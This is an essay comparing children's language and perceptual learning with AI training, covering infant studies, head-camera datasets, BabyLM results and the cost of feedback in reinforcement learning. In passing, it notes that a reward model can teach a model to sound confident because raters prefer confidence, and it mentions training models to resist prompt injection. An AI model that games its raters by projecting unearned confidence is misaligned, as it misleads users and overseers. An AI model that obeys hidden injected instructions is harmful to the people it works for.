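Research on songbirds suggests that taking an active part may be important for learning. Kuhl and colleagues describe young zebra finches that learned a song from recordings when they could press a key to play it. If babies are like finches in this respect, they might be able to learn from something that responds to them, even if it isn't a person.

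Babies do learn some things from recordings. *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception* cites an experiment in which babies of 8 to 10 months regained the ability to tell apart faces of another race after three weeks of daily videos. In another, one-year-olds became sensitive to foreign rhythms from a CD that played while their parents went about the house. Language seems to be harder to learn this way. *Social Interaction Affects Neural Outcomes of Sign Language Learning* describes hearing children whose deaf parents tried and failed to teach them spoken English by television. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*, suggest that children may learn less from words on television than from words spoken by a parent, who often points at or looks towards what they are talking about. The estimates of how many words a child hears by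 adulthood count all words equally.

### Replies to babbling

The psychologist Michael Goldstein and his colleagues tested how the timing of a parent's response affects a baby's babbling. In their first experiment, published in 2003, mothers played with their eight-month-old babies as usual for ten minutes. For the next ten minutes, they smiled, moved closer and touched the baby when the researchers signalled, and then they returned to normal play. There were two groups of 15 mothers, according to the American news outlet KSL. The researchers signalled one group straight after the baby babbled and the other at times unrelated to the babbling. *How Much of Language Acquisition Does Operant Conditioning Explain?* (Sturdy and Nicoladis, 2017) reports that babies who got prompt responses babbled more, and in a more speech-like way, than the others.

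The mothers were told not to speak, so these babies weren't copying anything. Sturdy and Nicoladis see the result as ordinary learning from reward, in the same way that a cat learns to escape a puzzle box faster each time because there is fish outside.

Goldstein and Jennifer Schwade then asked mothers to reply in words or sounds. *Social feedback to infants' babbling facilitates rapid phonological learning* (2008) reports that nine-month-olds changed their babbling to match the pattern of their mothers' speech, but only when the mothers replied promptly. According to *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words*, babies whose mothers answered with resonant vowels, which have a full, speech-like sound, produced more of them, and babies who heard words with alternating consonants and vowels produced more syllables with that structure. They picked up the structure without copying the particular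 consonants and vowels.

A smile contains very little information, as Turing said of rewards in general. A spoken reply also provides an example, just after the baby has tried something similar. That may be why a few minutes were enough to change how babies babbled. But a change during one laboratory visit is much less than learning to talk, and neither experiment shows that babies who rarely get such replies fail to learn.

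### Children whom adults seldom address

In much of the world, adults don't talk to babies as these mothers did. Alejandrina Cristia and colleagues (2019) estimated from observations of daily life among the Tsimane of Bolivia that children under four receive less than a minute of one-to-one talk per daylight hour. At twelve daylight hours a day, that is less than 75 hours a year. Sturdy and Nicoladis add that parents in Western Samoa don't simplify their speech for small children, and that in some cultures adults don't address children directly until the children begin to speak. All typically developing children in these societies learn to talk.

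The Tsimane study measured how much speech children received but not how fast their own speech developed. Marisa Casillas and colleagues (2020) measured both in a Tseltal Mayan village in Mexico. Children there heard less than four minutes per hour of speech addressed to them, but they began to babble, say words and combine words at about the usual ages.

So children don't need a devoted conversational partner to acquire a language. They may need conversation around them, from people whose actions give the words meaning. Tsimane and Tseltal children have this all day, while Kuhl's babies had only five hours with a new language. Live interaction may matter most when time is short, and a child who overhears speech for years may need much less of it. Tsimane and Tseltal children also get responses, since a parent can answer a baby's cry or gesture by picking the baby up.

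### Deaf children who meet language late

Some children receive care but very little language. Nielson and Mayberry (2025), in *Production of real signs but not pseudosigns affected by age of acquisition*, note that more than 90% of deaf children are born to hearing families. These children can't fully hear the speech around them, and usually no one at home signs. Some don't encounter a language they can fully perceive until school or their teens.

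Elissa Newport tested 30 deaf adults who had used American Sign Language every day for at least 30 years. According to *American Sign Language Syntax and Analogical Reasoning Skills*, all of them understood basic word order almost perfectly, but they differed in how they built complex signs from smaller meaningful parts. Those who had started after age 12 left out required parts or used them inconsistently. Even those who had started at four to six did worse than those who had signed from birth, despite decades of daily use.

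Late starters also have trouble with foreign languages, so the difficulty might come from starting any language late. Mayberry (1993), in *First-Language Acquisition After Childhood Differs From Second-Language Acquisition*, tested this by asking deaf adults to repeat long and complex sentences in sign. Twenty-seven had been born deaf and learned sign as their first language, some of them starting in late childhood. Nine others had grown up hearing and speaking English, lost their hearing in late childhood and then learned to sign. These nine did better than those who had started their first language at the same age. In later work, which McGill University announced in 2002, Rachel Mayberry and her colleagues found that people who had learned a language early, spoken or signed, did well at learning another one later, while deaf adults with little early language did badly.

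*First language acquisition differs from second language acquisition in prelingually deaf signers* (Cormier, Schembri and colleagues, 2012) found a similar pattern in Britain. Among people who started British Sign Language by about age eight, those who started later were worse at judging whether its sentences were grammatical. This decline did not continue among people who started after eight, who seem to have had English to build on. The study accounted for differences in reading and non-verbal IQ, but late signers may differ from early ones in other ways, such as schooling, because researchers can't assign children to go without language.

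These studies make it harder to express competence as a number of hours, because people evidently gained more from an hour of language at age two than at twenty. Mayberry and Kluender (2017), in *Rethinking the critical period*, attribute this to how early language and the growing brain shape each other. If they are right, the deadline for learning language comes from how brains develop, and we have no reason to expect the same deadline in a machine.

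### Knowledge no one could rediscover

Language gives a child access to what other people know. Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) tested whether young children are cleverer than apes in general or especially good at learning from others. They gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On tests about space, quantity and cause, the children and the chimpanzees each got about 68% right. On social tests, such as following someone's gaze or learning from a demonstration, the children got 74% right and the apes about half that. In one social test, an experimenter showed how to open a tube with a reward inside. The children copied the method, while the apes tended to bite the tube or try to smash it.

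The comparison was somewhat unfair to the apes, since they had to learn from a member of another species. The children had also spent two and a half years among people who taught them things, so the test can't separate an inherited talent for social learning from practice at it. But it suggests that human toddlers are not much better than chimpanzees at dealing with objects on their own.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that adults need other people to learn almost as much as children do. One of his examples is bitter manioc, a root that releases cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash it, separate the fibre, the starch and the liquid, and leave the solids for two days before baking them. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness. Someone who only boiled it would save hours of work every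 day and notice nothing wrong, perhaps for years, until the remaining cyanide damaged their health. No one could easily discover the full procedure by trial and error, because the harm takes too long to appear.

Henrich also tells of the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran short of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people ate cakes made from a fern called nardoo. The explorers learned to grind it but not to prepare it fully, and they grew weaker while eating large amounts, and both died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

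These cases are dramatic, and people rediscover plenty of simpler techniques. But the cases are still evidence that experience can be compressed. Generations of Tukanoans found a safe procedure, each presumably changing a step or two, and a girl can learn it by helping her mother, without repeating the trials. She may not learn why it works, though, so if the roots changed she might not know which step to alter.

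### Language models as a cultural technology

Language models draw on this inheritance much more than any child does, since they learn from the writing of millions of people without having lived among any of them. Gopnik concludes that we should think of them as a cultural technology, like writing or print, and not as minds. She discussed the comparison with printing presses on a podcast (Eagleman, 2025, *What if AI is not actually intelligent?*), and she, Henry Farrell and colleagues made the full argument in *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (2025). They compare language models to libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which organise knowledge spread among many people so that others can use it. A market price, for example, summarises what thousands of buyers and sellers know without being intelligent, and they think a language model summarises human writing in a similar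 way.

Gopnik compares AI to the tale of stone soup, in which strangers offer to make soup from stones, then persuade the villagers to improve it with carrots, onions and meat. In her version, engineers promise intelligence from a few algorithms, then ask for everybody's writing and pictures, and then for people to rate the answers. She prefers this to the story of the golem, the clay figure of legend that comes to life and escapes control. Many people imagine AI as a golem, but the Templeton Foundation quotes her as saying that this is "not the story that actually captures what the current systems are doing". The Humanist Review's *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (2026) presents her most recent account, which adds a third story, about a digital child.

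Children learn by copying adults, but they also discover things for themselves through small experiments of the kind Gopnik studies, in which they test what they believe against what happens. A model trained only to predict text cannot run such experiments. If most people wrote that boiling makes bitter manioc safe, the model would learn that, whether or not it was true.

One reply is that people inherit most of their knowledge too, so a standard that disqualified a system from being intelligent for this reason would also disqualify most people. Henrich argues that nearly everything a competent adult knows came from someone else, and that a person left to work it out alone would soon struggle to survive, as Burke and Wills did.

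A better reply is that developers no longer train models only to predict text. Reinforcement learning lets a model try something and learn from the result, as a child does when testing whether a block starts the machine. A printing press can't learn this way. Models can also find things that nobody has written down. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose programs and a scoring program tests them, found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers in 48 multiplications. The best general method until then, from 1969, took 49. AI models have made many more mathematical discoveries since.

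Gopnik could answer that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring program, so the system still depended on human contributions. That is true, but parents and teachers do much the same for a child. The cultural-technology view now looks too narrow for subjects in which a program can quickly check an attempt. The view is more persuasive about the rest of what a twenty-year-old knows. Whether a joke has hurt a colleague, or whom to trust in a new office, depends on how particular people react, and mostly nobody writes that down. A model can read many descriptions of such moments, but like Kuhl's babies in front of the television, it can't influence what the people in them do next.

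## What do AI models learn from a child's own experience?

Children and AI models learn in different ways and from different material, so comparing a four-year-old with an ordinary language model can't show which difference matters more. A more direct test is to train a model on recordings of what a child saw and heard. If the model learns what the child learned, the recordings contained enough information and the model's method was good enough to use it. If the model fails, either its method is worse than the child's or the child had something that the recordings leave out.

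Pandey and colleagues ran this test on newborn chicks. The nearest equivalent for a baby is a camera that the parents put on the baby's head.

### Video from a child's head

*EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026) describes the two standard collections of such video. SAYCam, published in 2021, has about 400 hours of video and sound from three children. BabyView has sharper pictures and many more families, and it grew from more than 800 hours to about 1,500 over its 2025 releases. Researchers who need only words can use CHILDES, an archive of transcribed conversations with children that has about 29 million words of English.

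Eight hundred hours is only about three months of a small child's waking life. The English transcripts in BabyView's 2026 release contain 4.67 million words, while an American child hears roughly 20 million by age three.

The recordings also leave out touch, so a model can't learn from them how heavy a cup is or how hard to grip it. Like the kitten carried in the gondola, the model receives views that change with movements it doesn't control. The microphone picks up a parent's replies to the child, but the model can't get replies to anything it produces.

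### Predicting the next glimpse

The best results so far are in vision. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained a network on BabyView without labels. A world model is a learned model that predicts what will happen next, or what an action would cause. "Zero-shot" means the network does a task without having seen examples of it.

Each training example is a pair of video frames, taken between 150 and 450 milliseconds apart. The computer cuts each frame into 1,024 small square patches. The network sees the whole of the first frame, f₁, but only a random 10% of the patches in the second, f₂. It has to fill in the rest. Training adjusts its parameters to minimise the average of

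‖f₂ − f̂₂‖²,

the squared difference between the real second frame and the predicted one, f̂₂.

The network has to get the cup's appearance from the first frame, because a hundred or so scattered patches are too few to show it, and use the patches to work out which way the cup is about to move, which the first frame can't show. It therefore learns to treat appearance separately from motion, and a few patches come to control the motion.

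Aw and colleagues use these controls to question the trained network. To find out which pixels belong to a cup, for instance, they:

1. take one small patch of the cup and place it slightly to one side in the second frame, as if the cup had moved;
2. let the network predict the rest of that frame, in which the whole cup usually moves and the table stays put;
3. compare this with the prediction for an unchanged patch, and mark every pixel that moved by more than a set amount.

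Other small changes answer other questions. Adding a faint mark to a point in the first frame shows where that point has moved in the second. To judge depth, the researchers give the network two views from side-by-side positions, like a pair of eyes, and measure how far each point shifts between them, since near things shift more than distant ones.

Trained on 868 hours of video from 34 children, the network judged which of two points was farther away with over 90% accuracy. Its ability to track points through real video was competitive with that of programs trained on labelled examples. It picked out objects about as well as some programs trained on a large set of photos in which people had outlined the objects, but not as well as the best one. On a new test of simple physics, in which a hand pushes, lifts or separates things, it was right nearly every time in almost all categories.

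Aw and colleagues also used the physics test to compare different learning methods on the same data. The children's video contained enough information for these tasks, but not every method could extract it. V-JEPA2, another network that learns from unlabelled video, scored near 100% in most categories after its usual training, but not when they trained it on BabyView alone. The same happened on a smaller scale with their own network, which did substantially worse when they changed its training to hide equal parts of both frames.

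The researchers trained another copy on 132 hours of video, about two weeks of waking time, recorded by one child between the ages of 9 and 30 months. It did about as well as the original on most tasks, even when it saw the clips only once and in roughly the order the child had lived them, with some shuffling within each day or shorter period. Most networks need many passes through shuffled data, so this experiment is closer to a child's situation than most others of its kind.

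The network is harder to compare with a child, because no child took the same tests. Aw and colleagues assumed that people would score near the maximum and used the best trained programs as a stand-in. The physics test was also lenient. It showed the network where the hand would end up, and a prediction passed if it was closer to the real second frame than the first frame was. No test checked whether the network can keep track of a toy hidden behind a cushion, which takes a memory longer than two frames. The main tests didn't cover weight either, and the network has no names for anything. When several things might happen next, it predicts a blurred average of them.

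The network learned about objects from video, but the researchers supplied the questioning procedures, a prior that specifies how to use that knowledge to answer a question. Aw and colleagues suggest that evolution may have given babies something similar, since a few short procedures would easily fit in a genome. Their experiment therefore supports a middle position between learning everything and inheriting everything.

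### Why children's word learning speeds up

A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. Frank measured this change with records from 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. The records were checklists of the words each child could say, which parents had filled in at least three times when the child was between 8 and 36 months old.

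Earlier researchers had compared each word to a bucket. Every time the child hears the word, a drop falls in, and the child knows the word once the bucket is full. Frank lets the drops grow. In his model, the probability that a child says a word depends on the child's ability θ and the word's difficulty δ:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)), with θ = ξ + κ log(t / 18) + log H.

Here t is age in months, ξ is how efficiently the child learns at 18 months, and H is the number of waking hours in a month. Rearranging the formula shows that the odds of saying a word, P / (1 − P), grow in proportion to t^κ. Every hour of listening therefore adds the same amount to the odds if κ is 1, while later hours add more if κ is above 1.

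Estimates of the exponent κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. If 10% of children say a word at 18 months, about 11% would say it at 20 months with a κ of 1, compared with about 28% with a κ of 12.

For comparison, Frank trained copies of GPT-2, a language model design from 2019, on up to 24 million words from CHILDES. For these models, the exponent for individual words clustered around 1. Their average error fell by a steady proportion as the data grew, following the scaling law

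L = E + B / D^0.32,

where D is the number of words read and E is the error that no amount of reading could remove. Each doubling of D removes about a fifth of the avoidable error that is left, whether the model has read one million words or twenty.

Parents' checklists are a reasonable measure of vocabulary, but they record only what a child says. A child who has understood "spoon" for months may start saying it, along with thirty other words, when their tongue and lips become easier to control. The checklist would then show a burst of word learning, even though the child already understood some of the words. Frank acknowledges this problem, and also that a good statistical fit doesn't show what causes the acceleration. The size of the exponent is therefore less certain than the existence of a difference.

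The cause matters for AI. Small children's memory improves and they recognise words faster as their brains mature, and a machine doesn't need to wait for that. But children also learn how to learn. A child who knows "cup" and hears "pass me the whisk" can guess that the whisk is the other thing on the table. Language models develop a comparable ability, called in-context learning, to pick up a new pattern from the text they are given, but they need more language first. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that the circuits needed for in-context learning form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, roughly ten to twenty times the number of words Patel thinks a person meets by eighteen.

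### Grammar on a child's budget

The BabyLM challenge, which Charpentier and colleagues describe, is a yearly competition to train the best language model on a limited number of words. The call for the fourth round, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), sets limits of 10 million and 100 million words and adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* (2025) explains that the larger limit is meant to be close to the number of words a person might encounter in their first 13 years. Since 2025, the rules have also limited models to about ten passes through their training text.

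An autonomous AI research system at Zhejiang University designed and trained the model that, on 8 September 2026, led the English models trained on 10 million words. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares it with nine other leading entries. The table adds a model that learns how to split words into pieces as it trains, the strongest of those trained on 100 million words in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026).

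| Test | Guessing | Ten leading entries, 10 million words | One 2026 model, 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair | 50% | 67–73% | 78% |
| Saying where an object is after several moves | 20% | 17–29% | 22% |
| Judging everyday physical actions | 37.5% | 36–41% | 40% |

These models have learned a good deal of grammar, but most score close to chance on the other two tests. Training on ten times as much text made little difference to those results, although the two columns come from different designs.

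Earlier entries scored even higher on grammar. Bazin and colleagues report that the best scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million, while individual adults score about 90%. But only about a tenth of that entry's training text was speech to children, and the rules at the time let its designers train it on the same text as many times as they liked.

The averages also hide nearly complete failures on some constructions. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is", because it belongs to the main clause. A learner who moved the first would say "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Bazin and colleagues found that models trained on less than 100 million words hardly beat guessing on questions like this, whatever kind of text they had read. Children process sentences much as adults do by about age five, after hearing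 some 50 million words. A model trained on as many words as a child hears therefore learns most of the common grammar but almost nothing about rarer constructions.

The 2025 round also tested whether replies help, by letting a small "student" model learn from a larger "teacher" model. In the winning entry, the student finished a story and the teacher scored the result for coherence, readability and creativity. Charpentier and colleagues reported a language-skills score of 54.4 for the student, about the same as the 55.4 for a plain GPT-2 trained only on its 100 million words of text. The best design trained only on text scored 63. A mark out of ten for a whole story is little like a parent's reply, so this is weak evidence about conversation in general.

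### One family's conversation

The competition's texts include film subtitles, encyclopedia articles and children's books. Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, used only what BabyView's microphones picked up in 20 English-speaking homes. They trained one model on each family's data and another on all the families' data combined, about 2.8 million tokens.

The smaller standard version of GPT-2 scored an average of 55% at choosing grammatical sentences when trained on data from a single family, and 67% when trained on data from all of them. Its grasp of word meaning improved less. The correlation between its judgements of how similar two words are and people's judgements rose from 0.05 to 0.15. Its score on a test of basic knowledge about the world stayed at 50%, the score expected from guessing.

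Models trained on speech from families who talked similar amounts also differed in quality. Varied sentence structure and predictable word pairings seemed to help, but with 20 families and 175 measured features, it's hard to be sure which features mattered.

Feng and Frank followed this up in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026), using a larger release of the same recordings. They trained models on 100,000 words from each of 16 children's homes, then tested every model on new conversation from every home. All 16 children's models were best at predicting the home they came from, by an average of 0.77 bits a word, and part of this advantage remained six to twelve months later.

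Most of the advantage had little to do with what we would call understanding. About 95% of it came from words absent from the model's training data, which made up only 6% of the test. These included names, household words and transcription errors, and were presumably more common in other homes. A program that only counted sequences of up to five words found nearly the same pattern of similarities between homes. When Feng and Frank mixed speech from more children without increasing the total amount, the models predicted the combined conversation better, but their grammar did not clearly improve.

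Children raised in one home can talk to people from another, so they must learn something more general than these models did. But the comparison is harsh on the models, because they were trained on so little language. At the average rate that Frank takes from earlier studies of American families, a child hears 100,000 words in less than a week and the 2.8 million tokens in *Baby Scale* in about five months. A child who hears little speech could take around two years to hear that many tokens. A baby who had heard five months of talk wouldn't do well on these tests either.

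### Matching words to things

Text alone can't show a model what a cup is. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a model on 61 hours of SAYCam video from one child, paired with the words spoken at the time. Contrastive training made the model's internal descriptions of a picture and its accompanying words more similar, and made those of mismatched pairs less similar. The model learned to match some words to the right objects. This showed that ordinary family life contains usable clues to what words mean, and that a general learning method can pick up some of them.

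That result has been hard to extend. Lin and colleagues used 863 hours of BabyView to train two kinds of model, one contrastive and one that learned to produce the words that went with a picture. They tested both with about 3,700 questions built from words in the training speech, then trained both on other collections of similar size. They also scored each collection for how well its words matched its pictures, from 0 (no better than random pairing) to 1 (perfect separation).

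| Training data | Match between words and pictures | Contrastive model | Word-producing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults' head-camera video | 0.04 | 51% | 49% |
| BabyView | 0.06 | 54% | 51% |
| Instructional video | 0.42 | 56% | 52% |
| Captioned photographs | 0.97 | 67% | 62% |

The models trained on BabyView scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, so they had learned almost nothing about what words refer to. The speech in the recordings is often about something out of view, as when a parent says "shall we go to Grandma's?" while the child is looking at a sock.

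The photographs are also clearer than video from a toddler's head, and they may look more like the test pictures. To rule out these differences as the explanation, Lin and colleagues kept the photographs and shuffled the captions. The contrastive model's score fell from 66.5% to 64.6% when half the captions were wrong, to 61.2% when three quarters were, and to chance when all of them were. Mismatched captions are therefore enough to cause the failure. But the model still did well when only a quarter of the captions were exactly right, so a model can learn from sparse clues if some of them are clear.

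The matching score comes from a model trained on pictures and text from the web, which may miss connections that a toddler would see. 863 hours is about as long as a three-month-old has been awake, and babies understand hardly any words at that age. The fairest comparison is with the captioned photographs, where the same models learned much more from a similar amount of material.

### What might be missing

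When models learn from the same kind of data as children, the gap between them looks small for seeing how objects move over a fraction of a second, moderate for common grammar, and large for unusual sentences, word meanings and everyday knowledge. Charpentier and colleagues describe a test in which models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children at noticing when someone breaks the unwritten rules of conversation, for instance by saying something irrelevant.

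More recordings would probably help, since none of these collections covers even one child's first year. Models trained on 100 million words still perform close to chance on everyday physics, so more text alone seems unlikely to be enough for them to learn it.

A better learning algorithm could also get more out of existing recordings. The vision network succeeded because its training exploited the fact that the parts of an object move together. Training on speech could similarly exploit people's tendency to talk about what they and their listener are attending to. Lin and colleagues suggest that models need to use pointing and gaze direction, and to connect words with events that happen a little earlier or later, as when a parent says "we're having a bath" before any water is running. They also suggest connecting words with actions and their effects. Nobody has yet shown that any of these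 would close the gap.

Handling objects is probably not essential for learning words, since the children in Milan who could barely move understood sentences about as well as others their age. But those children did have people to answer them. If models mainly need a better way of following other people's attention, much of what they need may already be in the video. If they need to ask "what's that?" about whatever they are curious about, a recording can supply only the answers to another child's questions.

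## Why is feedback scarce for AI systems?

A child who asks "what's that?" usually gets an answer within seconds. An AI model in training can try things, but developers have to arrange all the feedback it gets. Pretraining avoids this problem because the text supplies the right next token. Once the model starts doing tasks, someone has to show it what good work looks like or grade what it produces.

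### Four kinds of feedback and their costs

Expert demonstrations are worked examples for the model to imitate. Each contains a lot of information, because the expert writes every word of a good answer, but making one takes as long as doing the job. Patel cites job listings from Mercor and Surge, two companies that recruit people to make these examples. They have sought people to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings, and consultants to write market research. Patel says this industry already earns billions of dollars a year and will soon earn tens of billions.

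Human ratings take less time, because judging an answer is usually quicker than writing one. A rater reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to give every answer a score r that fits the raters' choices:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The reward model can score millions of new answers without a person, but it copies the raters' mistakes. If raters tend to prefer confident answers, the model trained on its scores learns to sound confident.

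A third method is to have an expert list what a good answer to a particular task must contain, then have another model mark each attempt against the list. The expert is paid once per task, however many attempts follow. But an attempt gets no credit for good qualities that the expert forgot to list.

Verifiable rewards come from a program that, for example, checks a proof or runs tests on code. Running the check takes little effort, but someone first has to build the task. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Peter McIntyre says a shortage of human expertise holds this work back, and that anyone who tries to go too fast will "just produce slop". His company, Trajectory Labs, builds training environments for leading AI developers. Some of these environments train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the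 model will read. Designing realistic attacks takes specialists, and few are available to hire.

AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, according to Transformer, and tens of billions on computing. By some guesses, about a fifth of that computing also goes into generating data.

Patel thinks data is the main source of progress in AI. His evidence is that openly available models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. Rivals can collect a leading model's answers and train on them, but they can't see its developers' training tricks, so he infers that the tricks matter less than data. This inference is shaky, because a rival that trains on those answers gains some of the leading model's abilities, whether they came from data or from tricks.

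### How much a pass or fail can teach

A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit, the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information per attempt is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The average information in a pass-or-fail result is highest, at 1 bit, when the model succeeds half the time. If the model succeeds only once in a hundred attempts, the success carries log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, because it is unlikely, but each failure carries only about 0.015 bits. The average is then 0.08 bits per attempt, whether an attempt lasts a minute or a week.

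A page of text carries far more information. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), that a token gives a model up to 16 bits at the start of pretraining and about 3 bits for most of it. At 3 bits per token, a 500-word page of about 670 tokens carries roughly 2,000 bits.

| Chance of success | Bits per attempt | Attempts needed to match one page |
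|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 2,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 | 4,300 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 25,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 175,000 |

Longer tasks provide less feedback per token. Ord assumes at least 10,000 tokens for an attempt at a hard reasoning problem, and guesses a million for a software task that would take a person an hour and a half. Reinforcement learning on such tasks therefore gives at most one bit per 10,000 to 1,000,000 tokens. A model making a thousand attempts at such a software task would produce a billion tokens, or about 750 million words. Patel thinks a person encounters just over a quarter as many by adulthood.

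These figures are upper limits, and Ord warns against reading too much into them. Some bits are also more useful than others. Knowing whether an attempt worked is nearly always more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. A pretrained model may also already be capable of the right behaviour and only need to learn when to use it. Picking one of 1,000 possible strategies takes about 10 bits, far less than learning all 1,000 from scratch.

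That may be part of why reinforcement learning has worked so well. Ord's own explanation is that it teaches narrow skills in great depth, while pretraining teaches a little about everything. Google DeepMind once had a program that played Go better than any person but couldn't play noughts and crosses. Training one of the company's programs on an Atari game usually made it harder for that program to learn another. Ord expected that as developers relied more on reinforcement learning, their models would improve less in areas outside their training.

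A later paper, Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, uses results from OpenAI's models to argue that reinforcement learning has poor returns. Using 100 times as much computing to run a trained model improved its performance about as much as training it with 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that this comparison rests on little data, and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. The shortage of bits can't fully explain the result. If reinforcement learning needed 10,000 times as much computing at every level, its curve would start later but rise just as steeply. The curve would be flatter only if each unit of computing yielded less and less information as training went on, which may happen because attempts tend to get longer.

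### Getting more from each attempt

Developers can reward parts of an attempt instead of only the result. If a marker judges each of 20 steps in a solution as right or wrong, the model can receive up to 20 bits of feedback, and the marks indicate roughly where it went wrong. A score for partial success can also provide more than one bit. A computer can store the score as a 32-bit number, but Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. Step-by-step marking requires someone to know what a good step looks like, which is hard when a task has many possible routes.

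Another way is to have a stronger model correct a weaker one. The weaker model writes an answer, and at each point in the answer, the stronger model gives the probability of every token that could have come next. The weaker model then gets feedback on every token, as in pretraining, but on its own mistakes. This method requires a stronger model, so it can't be used to train the best model in the world.

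A model can sometimes generate its own feedback if it has more time to compute. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero searched ahead through many possible moves before choosing one, and training then adjusted its network to predict the result of the search without searching. Each game could therefore supply hundreds of bits of feedback, instead of the single bit for winning or losing.

The third way uses feedback the model can read instead of rewards. When a model's program crashes, for example, the computer prints an error message such as "line 40: expected a number but received text". That message contains dozens of bits and shows what to fix, so the model can correct the program within the same attempt. Ord's calculation leaves out this kind of learning because it counts only the information that reaches the model's parameters through the final reward. But unless training later reinforces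 the successful attempt, the model retains the lesson only while the message is in its context.

### Where answers are easy to check

Proof-checking programs can check every step of a mathematical argument, and fluent writing doesn't affect the result. Developers can also generate many problems, keep the ones whose solutions pass the check and train on them. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. In the same month, OpenAI published its AI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) also mentions that Levent Alpöge, with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

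*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), one of the clearest comparisons between AI models and experts, collected 50 unpublished physics problems from specialists in fields ranging from fluid flow to black holes. A world expert in the right field could typically solve one in a day or less. Many of the problems required adapting a published calculation to new conditions. One required moving a black-hole calculation from five dimensions to four, and two weaker models reused the five-dimensional formulas.

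GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems with no hints, at an average cost of $2.33. It still solved 46 without internet access, which suggests it had memorised much of the physics literature. The researchers at first marked several of its other answers wrong, then found that the experts had made the mistakes. The one problem it failed was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and no other model solved that one either.

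Astra had no body and no childhood, so this level of physics evidently doesn't require experience of either kind. It is less clear how much of Astra's success came from working on problems whose answers are easy to check. Physicists and mathematicians also write down an unusually large share of what they know, so pretraining gives a model a strong prior. Checking the answer also covers only part of the work. *PHYRD* (2026), a test in which models must reproduce and extend published physics, points out that an invalid argument can still reach the right number. The models' remaining failures on it include missing arguments as well as algebra mistakes.

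### Work that is slow or hard to judge

The same models do worse at ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six of them on tasks from its own staff's jobs, and none met the standard it sets for an employee. The two models in the title rank highest on Epoch's own index, which combines many benchmarks. One organisation's tasks are a small sample, but the result fits a September prediction by the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive and expected it to do best where answers can be verified and to have many problems in open-ended work.

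Chandra and colleagues noticed a similar divide within physics. When they asked models to propose new problems, the models concentrated on details that a physicist might find dull. The models were also poor at abandoning a problem that proved too hard and finding an easier one that was just as interesting. The researchers describe these as impressions because they had no way to measure either tendency. Developers can't easily train a model to have good taste in problems if physicists can't agree on how to score it.

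Some work produces clear results, but only after a long time. A manager who hires someone may need a year to find out whether the choice was good, and never learns how the rejected candidates would have done. A company can't hire a thousand people for one post to see which choices work out. Tom Reed, formerly of the research group GovAI, told Transformer that much of the information AI would need for research and business doesn't exist yet, because it is in people's heads or depends on studies no one has run. Recording experts at work might help, but McIntyre thinks the recordings would be too unstructured for current training methods. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought is more optimistic and expects the market to produce the data.

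People face the same shortage of results. A manager makes perhaps a few dozen hires in a career, far too few to learn from successes and failures alone. Much of what managers learn comes from colleagues' explanations and from noticing small problems long before it's clear whether a hire has worked out. A model can use explanations too. If a supervisor says it was too blunt with a customer, it can write a gentler reply straight away, though remembering the lesson next week is harder.

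### What a model keeps after a conversation

A model's parameters don't change during a conversation, so whatever it learns there is only in its context, the text it can currently read. When a user starts a new conversation, the model has no trace of the earlier one unless some other program saved it. Continual learning means lasting learning from experience after a system has been put to use. People do this all the time, and an AI system would need to do it to meet the standard of a twenty-year-old in a new job.

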